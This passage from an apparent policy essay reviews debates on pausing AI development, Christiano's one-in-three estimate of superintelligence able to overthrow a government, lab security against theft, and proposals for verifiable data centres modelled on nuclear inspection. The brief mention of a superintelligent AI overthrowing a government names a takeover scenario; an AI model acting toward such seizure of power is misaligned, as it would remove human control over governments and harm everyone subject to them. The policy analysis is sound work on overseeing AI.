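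Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, though he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows AI progress. He wants laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal them in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down. Better security would also help with verification, because a laboratory that can keep out spies can better control what an inspector sees.

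### Preparing before the politics allow it

Some work is worth doing under any of these forecasts. Panda, writing with James McKeon, urges technical experts to prepare even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Both come from nuclear policy, and they judge that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad, although technology also limited what was possible. They propose an expert verification exchange and want the people designing AI checks to spend more time with nuclear verification experts. Otherwise, excellent technical work may never lead to a diplomatic agreement or a lasting institution.

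IFP proposes a more detailed list of measures for the US government. A consortium of government and industry would build prototypes, run shared test sites and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Government research agencies would fund longer-term work, prize competitions would attract outsiders, and intelligence agencies would improve their own ways of monitoring foreign computing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would help lead the consortium, would receive at least $84 million a year for all its work. IFP chose these measures because they would be useful even if automated research turns out to be slow or harmless.

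This is a sensible test, because a verifiable data centre could also help American regulators check American companies. However, IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, while using the dialogue with China to prepare verification. A longer lead could allow more time for the research, but the controls could make Chinese officials less willing to take part in it.

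The United States has previously prepared for inspections that were not yet possible, with mixed results. It kept up research on detecting underground nuclear tests after 1963, but neglected inspection equipment and had to hurry when the Soviet Union finally admitted inspectors.

A verification device designed for today's chips may be obsolete before two governments agree to use it, a risk that seismologists did not face. Trained inspectors, rehearsed procedures and a list of who owns which chips would stay useful longer, as long as somebody keeps them up to date. Governments could start with those and keep the equipment adaptable, without deciding now whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right.
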